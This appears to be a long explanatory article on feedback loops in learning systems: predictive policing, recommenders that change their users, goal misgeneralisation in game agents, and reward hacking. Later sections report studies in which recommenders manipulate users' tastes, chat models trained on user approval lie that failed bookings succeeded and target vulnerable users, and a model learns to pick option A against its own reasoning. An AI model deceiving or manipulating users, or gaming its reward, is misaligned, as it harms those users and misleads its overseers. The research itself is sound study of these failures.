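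*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes discovered incidents, which officers come across on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents bring to the police. Residents can report a crime from anywhere, but officers discover crime only where they go, so the feedback loop comes from the discovered incidents.

### An urn for patrols

Their simplest model has one officer, two areas (A and B) and an urn with a ball for each past incident. Each day:

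1. Someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to that ball's area and puts the ball back.
2. If the officer finds an incident, the urn gains another ball for the same area.
3. If the officer finds nothing, the urn stays as it was.

Suppose the two areas have the same amount of crime, and the officer finds an incident on half of all visits to either. The first week might go like this:

| Day | A balls | B balls | Chance of A | Officer goes to | Incident found |
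|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | A | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | A | no |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% | A | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% | B | no |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 75% | A | yes |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 80% | A | yes |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 83% | | |

After six days, the records show four incidents in A and none in B. Every record is accurate, but the officer went to A five times and to B once, and the urn doesn't adjust for the number of visits.

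Each new ball matters less than the last. The first one moved the chance of A from 50 to 67 per cent, while one more ball among a thousand moves it by less than a tenth of a point. The share of patrols therefore settles down, but chance decides where. With equal crime rates and starting counts of n_A and n_B balls, the long-run share x of patrols that go to A is a random draw from a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

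x^(n_A − 1) × (1 − x)^(n_B − 1)

With one ball each, both exponents are zero and every share is equally likely. There is then a 40 per cent chance that one of two identical areas ends up with more than 80 per cent of the patrols. If old records give the areas 60 and 40 balls, the first area's share usually settles within 10 percentage points of 60 per cent, so the urn preserves the imbalance in the records. The Michigan urn guarded against this by adding a ball for the other treatment after a death, whereas a patrol that finds nothing adds no ball.

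Suppose that a visit to A finds an incident 10 per cent of the time and a visit to B 11 per cent. Ensign and colleagues say that an area's share of the police should match its share of the crime, which would give B about 52 per cent. They prove that B's share of the patrols instead tends to 100 per cent. When visits are split evenly, B gains 11 balls for every 10 that A gains. The extra balls send more patrols to B, which then gains a still larger share of the new balls.

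With rates this close, the runaway is extremely slow. The ratio of B balls to A balls grows roughly as the tenth root of the number of A balls, so from an even start it would take about 10 billion A balls to reach 10 to 1. Within the lifetime of any real system, early luck and old records would matter far more than a one-percentage-point difference in rates. Larger differences compound faster, and so do small ones if the system discards old incidents, because new balls then keep their influence on the ratio.

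### Drug crime in Oakland

PredPol, a commercial forecasting system released in 2011, borrowed its model from the study of earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into squares of 500 by 500 feet and estimates the rate of crime in square r at time t as

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

μ_r is the square's usual rate, and the sum adds a temporary rise after each past incident, which happened at time t_i. θ sets the size of the rise, and ω sets how quickly it fades. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a critic's explanation that the model suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs are everywhere, so they register an earthquake wherever it happens.

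In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested the published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because a national health survey measures drug use independently of the police. They applied the survey to a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics, and estimated that drug users were spread fairly evenly across the city. But in 2010, police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income districts as elsewhere.

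They then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. No patrols acted on these forecasts, so the feedback loop did not contribute to this disparity, which came entirely from the records.

Lum and Isaac added the feedback loop in a second simulation. They assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they fed the extra incidents into later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between targeted squares and the rest grew wider than in the first simulation.

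Ensign and colleagues used the same data in their urn model. They compared the area with the most recorded drug incidents to the area with the second most, and then to a randomly chosen area.

| | Top area and runner-up | Top area and random area |
|---|---|---|
| Past incidents on record | 609 and 379 | 609 and 7 |
| Estimated drug incidents per day | 3.69 and 2.82 | 3.69 and 2.36 |
| Top area's share of the records | 61.6% | 98.9% |
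| Top area's correct share of patrols | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Share it tended towards in the urn | 100% | 100% |

In this version, each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory, and the simulations ran for 1,000 days. In the first comparison, the records were only about 5 points out, and the feedback loop caused the rest of the error. In the second, nearly all the error was already in the records before the first draw.

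The researchers also simulated PredPol, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents and choosing the officer's area at random, with probabilities proportional to the forecasts. Over 300 simulated years, the forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the correct share. The urn model also failed to reach the correct share, but it moved steadily to 100 per cent.

### Discounting what frequent patrols find

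The correction adds a second draw. When the officer finds an incident, someone draws another ball, and the new incident enters the urn only if that ball belongs to the other area. If x is A's current share of the balls, the chances of adding a ball on a given day become

- for A: x × λ_A × (1 − x)
- for B: (1 − x) × λ_B × x

where λ_A and λ_B are the chances that a visit finds an incident. The factor x(1 − x) is the same in both, so new balls arrive in the ratio of the crime rates, however uneven the patrols have been.

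Suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A and 100 go to B, and officers record an incident on 10 per cent of visits to each. They record 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The rule keeps a tenth of the incidents from A and nine tenths of those from B, which leaves 9 from each. Survey statisticians get the same effect by weighting each observation in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A similar weighting could correct the policy-gradient learner that locked in the worse option.

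With this filter on its input, the urn approached the correct shares in both Oakland comparisons, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around them with a lot of noise. The filter required no changes to PredPol's internal workings, but it discards most of the data (82 of the 100 incidents in the example) and works only if every area has some chance of a patrol. In the city that Jabri (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Policing*, PredPol picked the 24 highest-risk squares in each district for every shift. Reweighting cannot recover what officers would have found in a square that PredPol never picks. To use the correction there, the force would have to explore by sending some patrols at random.

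Reports from residents weaken the loop considerably. Let w_d and w_r be the weights of discovered and reported incidents, which add up to 1, and suppose that residents report crime in proportion to its true rate. A's share of patrols then settles where

x = λ_A (w_d x + w_r) / [λ_A (w_d x + w_r) + λ_B (w_d (1 − x) + w_r)]

For crime rates of 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, this gives:

| Weight of residents' reports | B's long-run share of patrols |
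|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% (correct) |

With equal weights in the first Oakland comparison, the top area would get about 60 per cent of patrols instead of the correct 57. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports reduce the error but don't remove it, and in their simulations PredPol still gave wrong results when the data included many reports. Their full correction discounts only the discovered incidents. It counts reports from the area without a patrol at full weight, because officers could not discover incidents there that day.

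### Was recorded crime the wrong target?

One could object that the loop is a side issue. If police records are a poor measure of crime, then a system that forecasts them has the wrong objective, and even perfect forecasts would do harm. Much of the support for this objection comes from Lum and Isaac. They write that such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime", and the 200-fold gap in arrests they report existed before any algorithm ran.

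I think the objection is right for drug crime in Oakland, but it does not explain the result in the urn model. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, so each record is sound and the number of incidents per visit would be a fair measure of crime. The patrols still end up in the wrong proportions. The correction by Ensign and colleagues keeps the same target and changes only which records reach the model.

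Two simulations that Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) review in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* show each fault without the other. Akpinar and colleagues generated artificial crime for Bogotá and removed incidents according to how often victims in each district report them. With no patrols in the simulation to create a loop, the forecasts still put too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom report. Chapman and colleagues scattered crime evenly at random and let PredPol direct the police. Clear hot spots formed within 48 days, but none formed when they switched off the feedback. (Only ten regions received police each day, so some concentration was unavoidable.)

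Lum makes the same distinction in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She writes that even if a police force began with representative data, acting on the forecasts would make the data unrepresentative.

The two faults need different remedies. If officers record more offences per visit in one area because they search people there more aggressively, the second draw will reproduce that excess. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution may fail when records no longer track true crime rates. Auditors can look for suspicious gaps by comparing similar areas, as *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes, but the paper warns that a gap does not show how much crime is missing.

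The standard of proportional patrols is also debatable. If the police only wanted to find as many incidents as possible, and extra patrols in B kept finding them at the same rate, the best policy would be to send every officer there. The runaway result for unequal rates is a failure only if the police also want accurate estimates or an even-handed spread of patrols. If the rates are equal, this defence fails because a lopsided split finds no more crime than an even one.

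### Evidence from real patrols

Researchers connected with PredPol replied in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), using data from a randomised trial in Los Angeles. They point out that such systems mostly use crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and car theft, so any feedback loop would send officers towards places where people call for help. Crimes that police discover themselves can be a small share of police data. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses account for around 80 per cent of reported crimes and police at the scene for about 6 per cent. If discoveries made up 6 per cent of the data, the urn in the first Oakland comparison would settle within half a percentage point of the correct share.

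In the trial, which ran in three police divisions from 2011 to 2013, officers received a daily map of 20 squares. An algorithm picked the squares on randomly chosen days, and a human analyst picked them on the others. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two sets of days. Arrests and recorded crime inside the squares were both roughly twice as high on the algorithm's days as on the analyst's, and arrests per crime were level or lower.

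This is good evidence that the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more skewed than an analyst's choices did, but it is weak evidence about the loop. Incidents found on the algorithm's days would have entered the records that both the algorithm and the analysts used afterwards, so comparing the days cannot detect a slow drift in the data. Brantingham and colleagues concede that they did not test whether arrests were biased on both kinds of day, and that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses data on arrests or discretionary crimes.

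Jabri measured how patrols change the crime records, which is the link the loop depends on. In November 2019, a large American jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes that its PredPol forecasts covered. The software kept computing the squares from the old forecasts without showing them to officers, which provided a natural comparison group. When officers received a square, serious property and violent crime there fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, or roughly 30 per cent. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 and traffic incidents by about 0.8, though the evidence for the traffic figure is weaker.

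Patrols can therefore either raise or lower the forecast that directs them. Gunshot calls were among PredPol's inputs there, so patrols raised the forecast by increasing those calls and lowered it by reducing burglaries and robberies. The second effect was several times larger. Patrols that deter crime change what the system predicts, much as a recommender can change its users, and a well-patrolled square may then look safer than it would be without officers. Traffic incidents were not an input, but they would have raised the forecast if they had been. Jabri found that the additional traffic arrests fell disproportionately on Black people.

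*Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an article by the American news outlet The Markup, analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 police forces and found that they fell most heavily on Black, Latino and poor neighbourhoods. It reported that some places had predictions every day, while many whiter and richer ones went years without any. PredPol's chief executive replied that people in the targeted areas reported more crime. He also said that the company advised against forecasting offences that leave officers a lot of discretion, but some forces had used the software for drug crime anyway.

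These figures cannot show how much of the concentration came from a feedback loop. In the 11 forces that supplied arrest data, arrests in an area were about as common on days without a prediction as on days with one. Officers may often have ignored the software, in which case its predictions could not have fed back into the records. In Plainfield, New Jersey, records showed officers at only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and the force said even those visits were coincidences. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) found that fewer than 100 of the Plainfield predictions it checked, under half a per cent, matched a reported crime.

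Ordinary hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers wherever past crime was densest, can also produce feedback loops. Semsar and colleagues compared it with PredPol by simulating 300 days of policing in Baltimore under eight combinations of staffing, crime type and reporting, and both methods developed loops. PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings and usually the fairest between Black and white neighbourhoods, but the researchers conclude that it amplified bias faster and might do worse over a longer period. In some settings the excess patrols went to white neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias depends on the city.

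### What became of the systems

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, took on its engineers and customers but told The Markup that it had bought none of the crime-prediction code. SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab, another forecasting product, in 2018, and an undated law-journal post by Momi describes its location-based forecasting as still in use.

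Place-based systems are also still used elsewhere. *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time* (Ali, November 2026) describes one that directs patrols in Dubai. Other forces forecast people instead of places. In September 2026, Techdirt, summarising an investigation by 404 Media, reported that units of the US Border Patrol analyse Americans' financial activity and pass names to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

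## A recommender that learns to change its users when the training method changes

A recommender system picks the articles or videos that a person sees. Like police patrols, its choices affect the data it learns from next. It can predict clicks better by learning more about its users, or by changing who uses the service and what they like until they are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed in simulations that a learner that ignores the second way can start to use it when designers change only the training method, not the reward.

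Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's input data caused by its own behaviour. A recommender that shows inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, which changes its mix of users. Reading a false story may also make people more likely to believe it, which changes what a given user will click. Some shifts are welcome, as when a good collision warning makes drivers brake and prevents some of the crashes it predicts.

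A learner has an incentive to cause a shift whenever the shift would improve its score. The incentive is hidden if the learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist, however long it trains. Because a shift improves the score only at later steps, designers can try to hide the incentive by making the learner myopic, so that it optimises only the present step. A myopic recommender may still change its users by accident.

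### A game against one's own last move

The main test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more now than cooperating, whatever the learner did last time, but cooperating makes the next reward 1 higher than defecting would. A learner that cooperates with probability p, independently at each step, averages (p − 1)/2 per step. This average is 0 if it always cooperates and −1/2 if it always defects.

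The designers want a learner that maximises only the present reward, so it should defect every time. Despite its name, cooperation is the unwanted behaviour, because it stands for giving up some accuracy now to make users easier to predict later.

The learner has one adjustable number, which sets its chance of defecting. It learns with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The discount factor is zero, so each update credits an action only with the reward from the same step. These updates favour defection on average, whatever the previous move was.

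In a second test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is 0. But if its guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step, instead of varying with variance σ². A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and can remove σ² from the next one. A myopic learner should ignore that later reduction and keep guessing 0.

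### How selection rewards influence

Population-based training trains many learners in parallel and adds an outer loop around their ordinary learning. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) to tune settings such as the learning rate while a model trains. In the version that Krueger and colleagues used, the outer loop scores all the learners every T steps and replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. It copies their weights and settings, then changes the copied settings slightly at random.

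In these tests, the score was the reward or loss at the last step of the interval, so it did not explicitly include long-term results. The outer loop can still favour cooperators, because the reward at any step includes a bonus of 1 if the previous move was cooperative. The bonus doesn't affect a learner's choice between its two possible actions, since it is the same for both, but it does affect the outer loop's comparison of learners, since a habitual cooperator probably cooperated on the previous step as well.

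Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that always cooperate and do not learn themselves, each earning 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 at the next step, and the outer loop replaces a cooperator with a copy of it. The copy then also earns 1/2, because the previous move in its game was cooperative, but the original earns −1/2. One step later, both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop begins to replace the defectors. Within a few more steps, all five cooperate again.

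### Results of the simple tests

Learners without an outer loop almost never failed either test. With population-based training, learners in large populations often failed, and shorter intervals between selections made failure more common. Shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to select, and larger populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner that the outer loop can copy.

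To separate the possible causes, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise total reward over the interval. This produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, which shows that a longer time horizon can be enough to cause it. Population-based training produced cooperation even with a one-step interval, so it must also make use of the link between a learner's present and previous moves.

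Q-learning can exploit the same link without an outer loop. The researchers set its discount to zero, made 10 per cent of its moves random, and had it estimate each action's value as the average of the rewards that followed it. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time, and this persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. In these runs, the estimates for both actions stayed near −0.07. Defecting after a cooperative move earns 1/2, which raises the estimate for defecting, but defecting again earns −1/2, which lowers it. By the formula above, an average reward of −0.07 corresponds to cooperating about 86 per cent of the time.

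These failures occurred only when the researchers set the first "previous move" to cooperation and gave the learner an artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2. Otherwise, Q-learning always learned to defect.

### Simulated news readers

The researchers then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, and the more loyal types arrive more often. A small neural network predicts which article the user will click and uses that prediction to choose the top article. The user's type then changes in two ways:

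- loyalty ← loyalty + 0.03 × interest in the top article
- interest in that type of article ← interest + 0.003, after which all the type's interests are rescaled

Twenty recommenders each served their own copy of this population. Every ten steps, the outer loop copied the most accurate recommenders over the least accurate ones without changing their settings. Over 20 trials, the copying made the recommenders learn faster and predict better. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and made the interests change more overall. The user base usually shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps.

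Higher accuracy might itself make a recommender change its users more, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60 per cent accuracy, those trained with copying caused more change than those trained without it, but at low accuracy they caused less. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

The simulation tests only whether the outer loop adds to the change in users. It did so only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. The simulation cannot show that real recommenders change their users, because its two update rules guarantee that the simulated recommenders will.

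### Moving learners between environments

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. With N learners and N copies, learner i is in copy (i + t) mod N at step t. If N is at least the number of steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

With swapping, a learner that cooperates in the game still loses 1/2, but the bonus of 1 goes to the next learner, which is a competitor, so cooperating lowers a learner's rank. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour in both tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. None of the Q-learning runs with swapping ended in mostly cooperative behaviour.

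Swapping recommenders between populations did not noticeably reduce the changes in the simulated news readers when the outer loop was running, and without the outer loop it mainly made learning harder. The twenty populations started identical but became different over time, so a recommender that moved to a new one was given users with different tastes. A real platform would have this problem from the start, because no two groups of users are identical.

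### One objective or two

Krueger and colleagues call this a specification problem. In their view, a performance measure specifies only the goal, and the choice of learning algorithm helps specify which means are acceptable.

The theory of performative prediction, which studies predictions that influence what they predict, makes the difference precise. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split the loss that a new model θ will have after deployment into two parts:

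Loss after deployment = L(θ, D(φ)) + [L(θ, D(θ)) − L(θ, D(φ))]

Here φ is the current model, D(φ) is the data that people produce while it is in use, and L(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data D. The first term measures learning, which is how well the new model fits present conditions. The bracketed term measures steering, which is how much the new model gains by changing the data.

A system that repeatedly retrains on its latest data minimises only the first term. If it converges, it reaches a stable point, which is a model that is the best one for the data it produces. An outer loop that compares deployed models selects for a low value of the whole sum. If the loss in the game is minus the reward, always defecting is the only stable point, but always cooperating gives the lowest loss after deployment, even though the reward table is the same.

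I think the outer selection is therefore a second objective, even though nobody wrote a new formula for it. The designers want defection, and perfectly maximising the present reward produces it, so the first objective is correct. The second is misspecified, because perfectly maximising the reward that learners earn after their own influence has taken effect produces cooperation, which the designers don't want. Jaderberg and colleagues already allow for two objectives, since the score that decides which models survive can differ from the function used to update them. The Q-learning failures are a clearer case of harm from the learning process, because they involved no selection and came from the way the learner estimated values.

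The same distinction applies to ordinary product testing. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, point out that a firm that trains on past data can only learn to predict its users, while a firm that chooses models by A/B tests, which try different versions on real users, can also steer their behavior. The firm may pick a model that makes people more predictable without changing its loss function. How much it gains this way depends on how much its choices can change users' behavior, and they can't change it much if users can easily switch to another service.

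### Outer loops on real platforms

YouTube now automates much of this outer loop. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that rewrite parts of the video-ranking model, including its reward. The model trains on an easily measured substitute for user satisfaction, and the agents run live experiments to see which changes improve the company's long-term metrics. The system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, while engineers working by hand run 1 to 10. One new reward formula raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05 per cent. *RecHarness* (2026) lists several similar systems.

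Krueger and colleagues warned about this structure, but YouTube's agents select settings and code instead of copying weights, which gives them less direct control over what the model learns. The company also chose the long-term metrics deliberately, and engineers review the results. Wang and colleagues do not measure whether the successful changes served existing tastes better or altered them, and either could raise the metrics.

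*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that when a recommender keeps retraining, an observer may not know whether it has learned about its users, whether the users have changed on their own, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. Even large experiments on how recommenders affect people reach opposite conclusions, according to *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025).

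*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. Retraining on the behaviour that the campaign prompted led the recommender to rearrange people's feeds, which left them more engaged with the platform after the campaign had ended. This is good evidence that a recommender can turn a brief change in behaviour into a lasting one, but the campaign caused the original change, so the experiment is not evidence that the recommender had learned to cause such changes.

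### When the reward itself favours changing users

In other studies, the designers explicitly aim for long-term engagement. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained simulated recommenders to maximize the same measure of engagement, either immediately or over a long horizon. They then scored the items users chose by three standards: the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

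| Scored by | Myopic | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. What users ended up consuming was worth nothing by their original tastes. The myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but less. Adding the other two scores to the training objective, as a penalty for moving tastes, largely prevented the shift but reduced engagement somewhat. The researchers deliberately built a simulation in which manipulation increases engagement, so the figures do not measure how common manipulation is.

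A long-horizon recommender may also manipulate users for very little gain. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated readers who become more partisan when they see articles from the other side. Over 30 recommendations, a Q-learning agent first identified which side a reader was on, then showed mostly opposing articles that the reader seldom clicked, and finally gained clicks from the reader's stronger partisanship. A crude policy that did not deliberately use this strategy received similar rewards, yet the agent learned the strategy every time the researchers retrained it. The reward allowed the manipulation, but the difference in clicks was too small to provide much incentive for it.

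The reward is more clearly at fault when chat models are trained on user approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The models learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, a model learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. The researchers blame imperfect feedback rather than the training method, and they found similar results with a second method. They expect stronger optimisation to make the manipulation more effective.

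## The game agent that learned to run right and not to collect the coin

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from feedback that contains no errors. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ended the episode and gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

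The agent saw only the pixels on the screen. It trained with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, which were too varied for it to memorise a few routes. It learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

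Such an agent still touches some coins by accident because they lie in its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their agent missed the coin less often than that, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and their agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible.

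In another test, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept running right every time. The critic, the part of PPO that predicts reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to its estimates. The policy had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value reaching the wall, although both had trained on the same rewards.

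Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. In the version by Shah and colleagues, an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. A maze game needed more variety, because an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

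### Goal misgeneralisation

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as occurring when a model in a new setting has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different goal instead. They count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, would make it do the task well. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or want to pursue it.

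One of their examples uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, and an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Each expression in the dialogues had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before it answered. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the user asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had responded. The ten dialogues fitted the rule "always ask something before answering" just as well as the rule "ask for whatever is missing".

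### Why correct rewards left the goal open

Suppose one designer gives 10 points for touching the coin and another gives 10 for reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels, both give the same reward in every episode. A learning algorithm that receives identical data from both designers cannot produce a coin collector for one and a runner for the other. When the coin moves, at least one designer will have an agent that doesn't do what they wanted, even though neither ever gave a wrong reward.

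Shah and colleagues work through a similar case with an assistant that books flights for a user, Alice. It searches for weights on cost, stops and night travel that predict her past bookings. Alice's true score for a flight is −cost − 5 × stops, minus 3 if it flies at night, but the assistant settles on +cost − 5 × stops, plus 2 if it flies at night. The table shows two past choices and an invented new one.

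| Choice | Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | cost 7, non-stop, night (booked) | −10 | 9 |
| first | cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| first | cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| second | cost 8, non-stop, night (booked) | −11 | 10 |
| second | cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| second | cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |
| new | cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
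| new | cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

The assistant predicts both past bookings correctly, then chooses the expensive night flight that Alice would like less. Both times, she had booked the only non-stop flight on offer, so her dislike of stops was enough to explain her choices. Those bookings didn't show whether she liked high prices and night travel.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in a model that learns to judge whether code is correct. Even if the engineer's labels are always right, instead of learning to predict whether the code works, the model may learn to predict what the engineer would say.

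### What the learning process adds

The training situations determine which policies the agent could learn. When several of these earn the same reward, the agent learns the one that the learning method's inductive biases favor.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analyse how the mix of training levels affects this failure. In the paper, a level is "distinguishing" if an agent can lose reward there by pursuing a proxy, a wrong goal that usually leads to the same behaviour as the right one. Suppose total reward per level lies between 0 and 1 and a share α of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average can therefore produce this agent whenever α ≤ ε. If 1 level in 100 is distinguishing, the agent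 loses at most 0.01 on average by ignoring the true goal. This proves only that the failure is possible, but in CoinRun, making 2 per cent of training levels distinguishing was enough to prevent much of it.

One proposed remedy is to train on the levels where the agent's regret is highest. An agent that pursues the proxy has high regret on levels where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour, so these levels become common in training. Existing methods that do this reduced goal misgeneralisation more than training on randomly drawn levels did, but they still failed in some cases. Designers also need to have such levels available and to reward the agent correctly on them.

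An agent's own actions can also create the new situation. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent is unskilled, chopping faster always earns more reward. Once it becomes skilled, it clears nearly all the trees and earns almost nothing for a long time before it learns restraint. When the researchers let regrowth fall to zero, the agent chops down all the trees and none grow back, which is a trap of the kind described earlier.

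When two features always go together in training, a test that separates them shows which one the method tends to make an agent follow. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it followed colour over shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that 12 maze agents, each trained to seek a single object, usually followed shape more than colour. The two studies used different images and training, so neither result is likely to be a general rule.

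Brown and Young also trained agents to seek one object and then another. After the second stage, the agents were still drawn to features of the first object, even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could significantly change what an agent preferred. The agents' choices were still fairly orderly. In about 90 per cent of the pairs the researchers had held back, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often.

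### Competence in pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent that becomes incompetent usually does less damage than one that competently pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and had often trained alongside a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following that partner even though it could see the penalties arriving, and it did far worse than an agent moving at random.

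Langosco and colleagues tell the two failures apart by asking whether a goal-seeking agent or a simple set of reflexes would be more likely to produce the observed path. They tested the method on artificial paths through a grid. It put the probability of goal-seeking at 99.99 per cent for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position and at 7 per cent for a random one.

Making an agent more competent can make goal misgeneralisation worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its surroundings. Improving that model should reduce the agent's mistakes, but if the agent has learned the wrong goal, it will also pursue that goal more effectively.

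### Option A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models. They used GRPO to train models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics questions with the correct answer always at option A, then tested them on questions with the options shuffled. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99 per cent of the time and got 26 per cent right, about the same as guessing. The same model trained on shuffled options got 67 per cent right.

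Some models could still do the mathematics. The 3-billion-parameter version often reached the correct number in its reasoning and then picked a wrong option, usually A. A language model used as a judge found this in 66 per cent of the version's answers, while a stricter check of the final number in the reasoning found it in 19 per cent. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not, so size alone does not protect a model.

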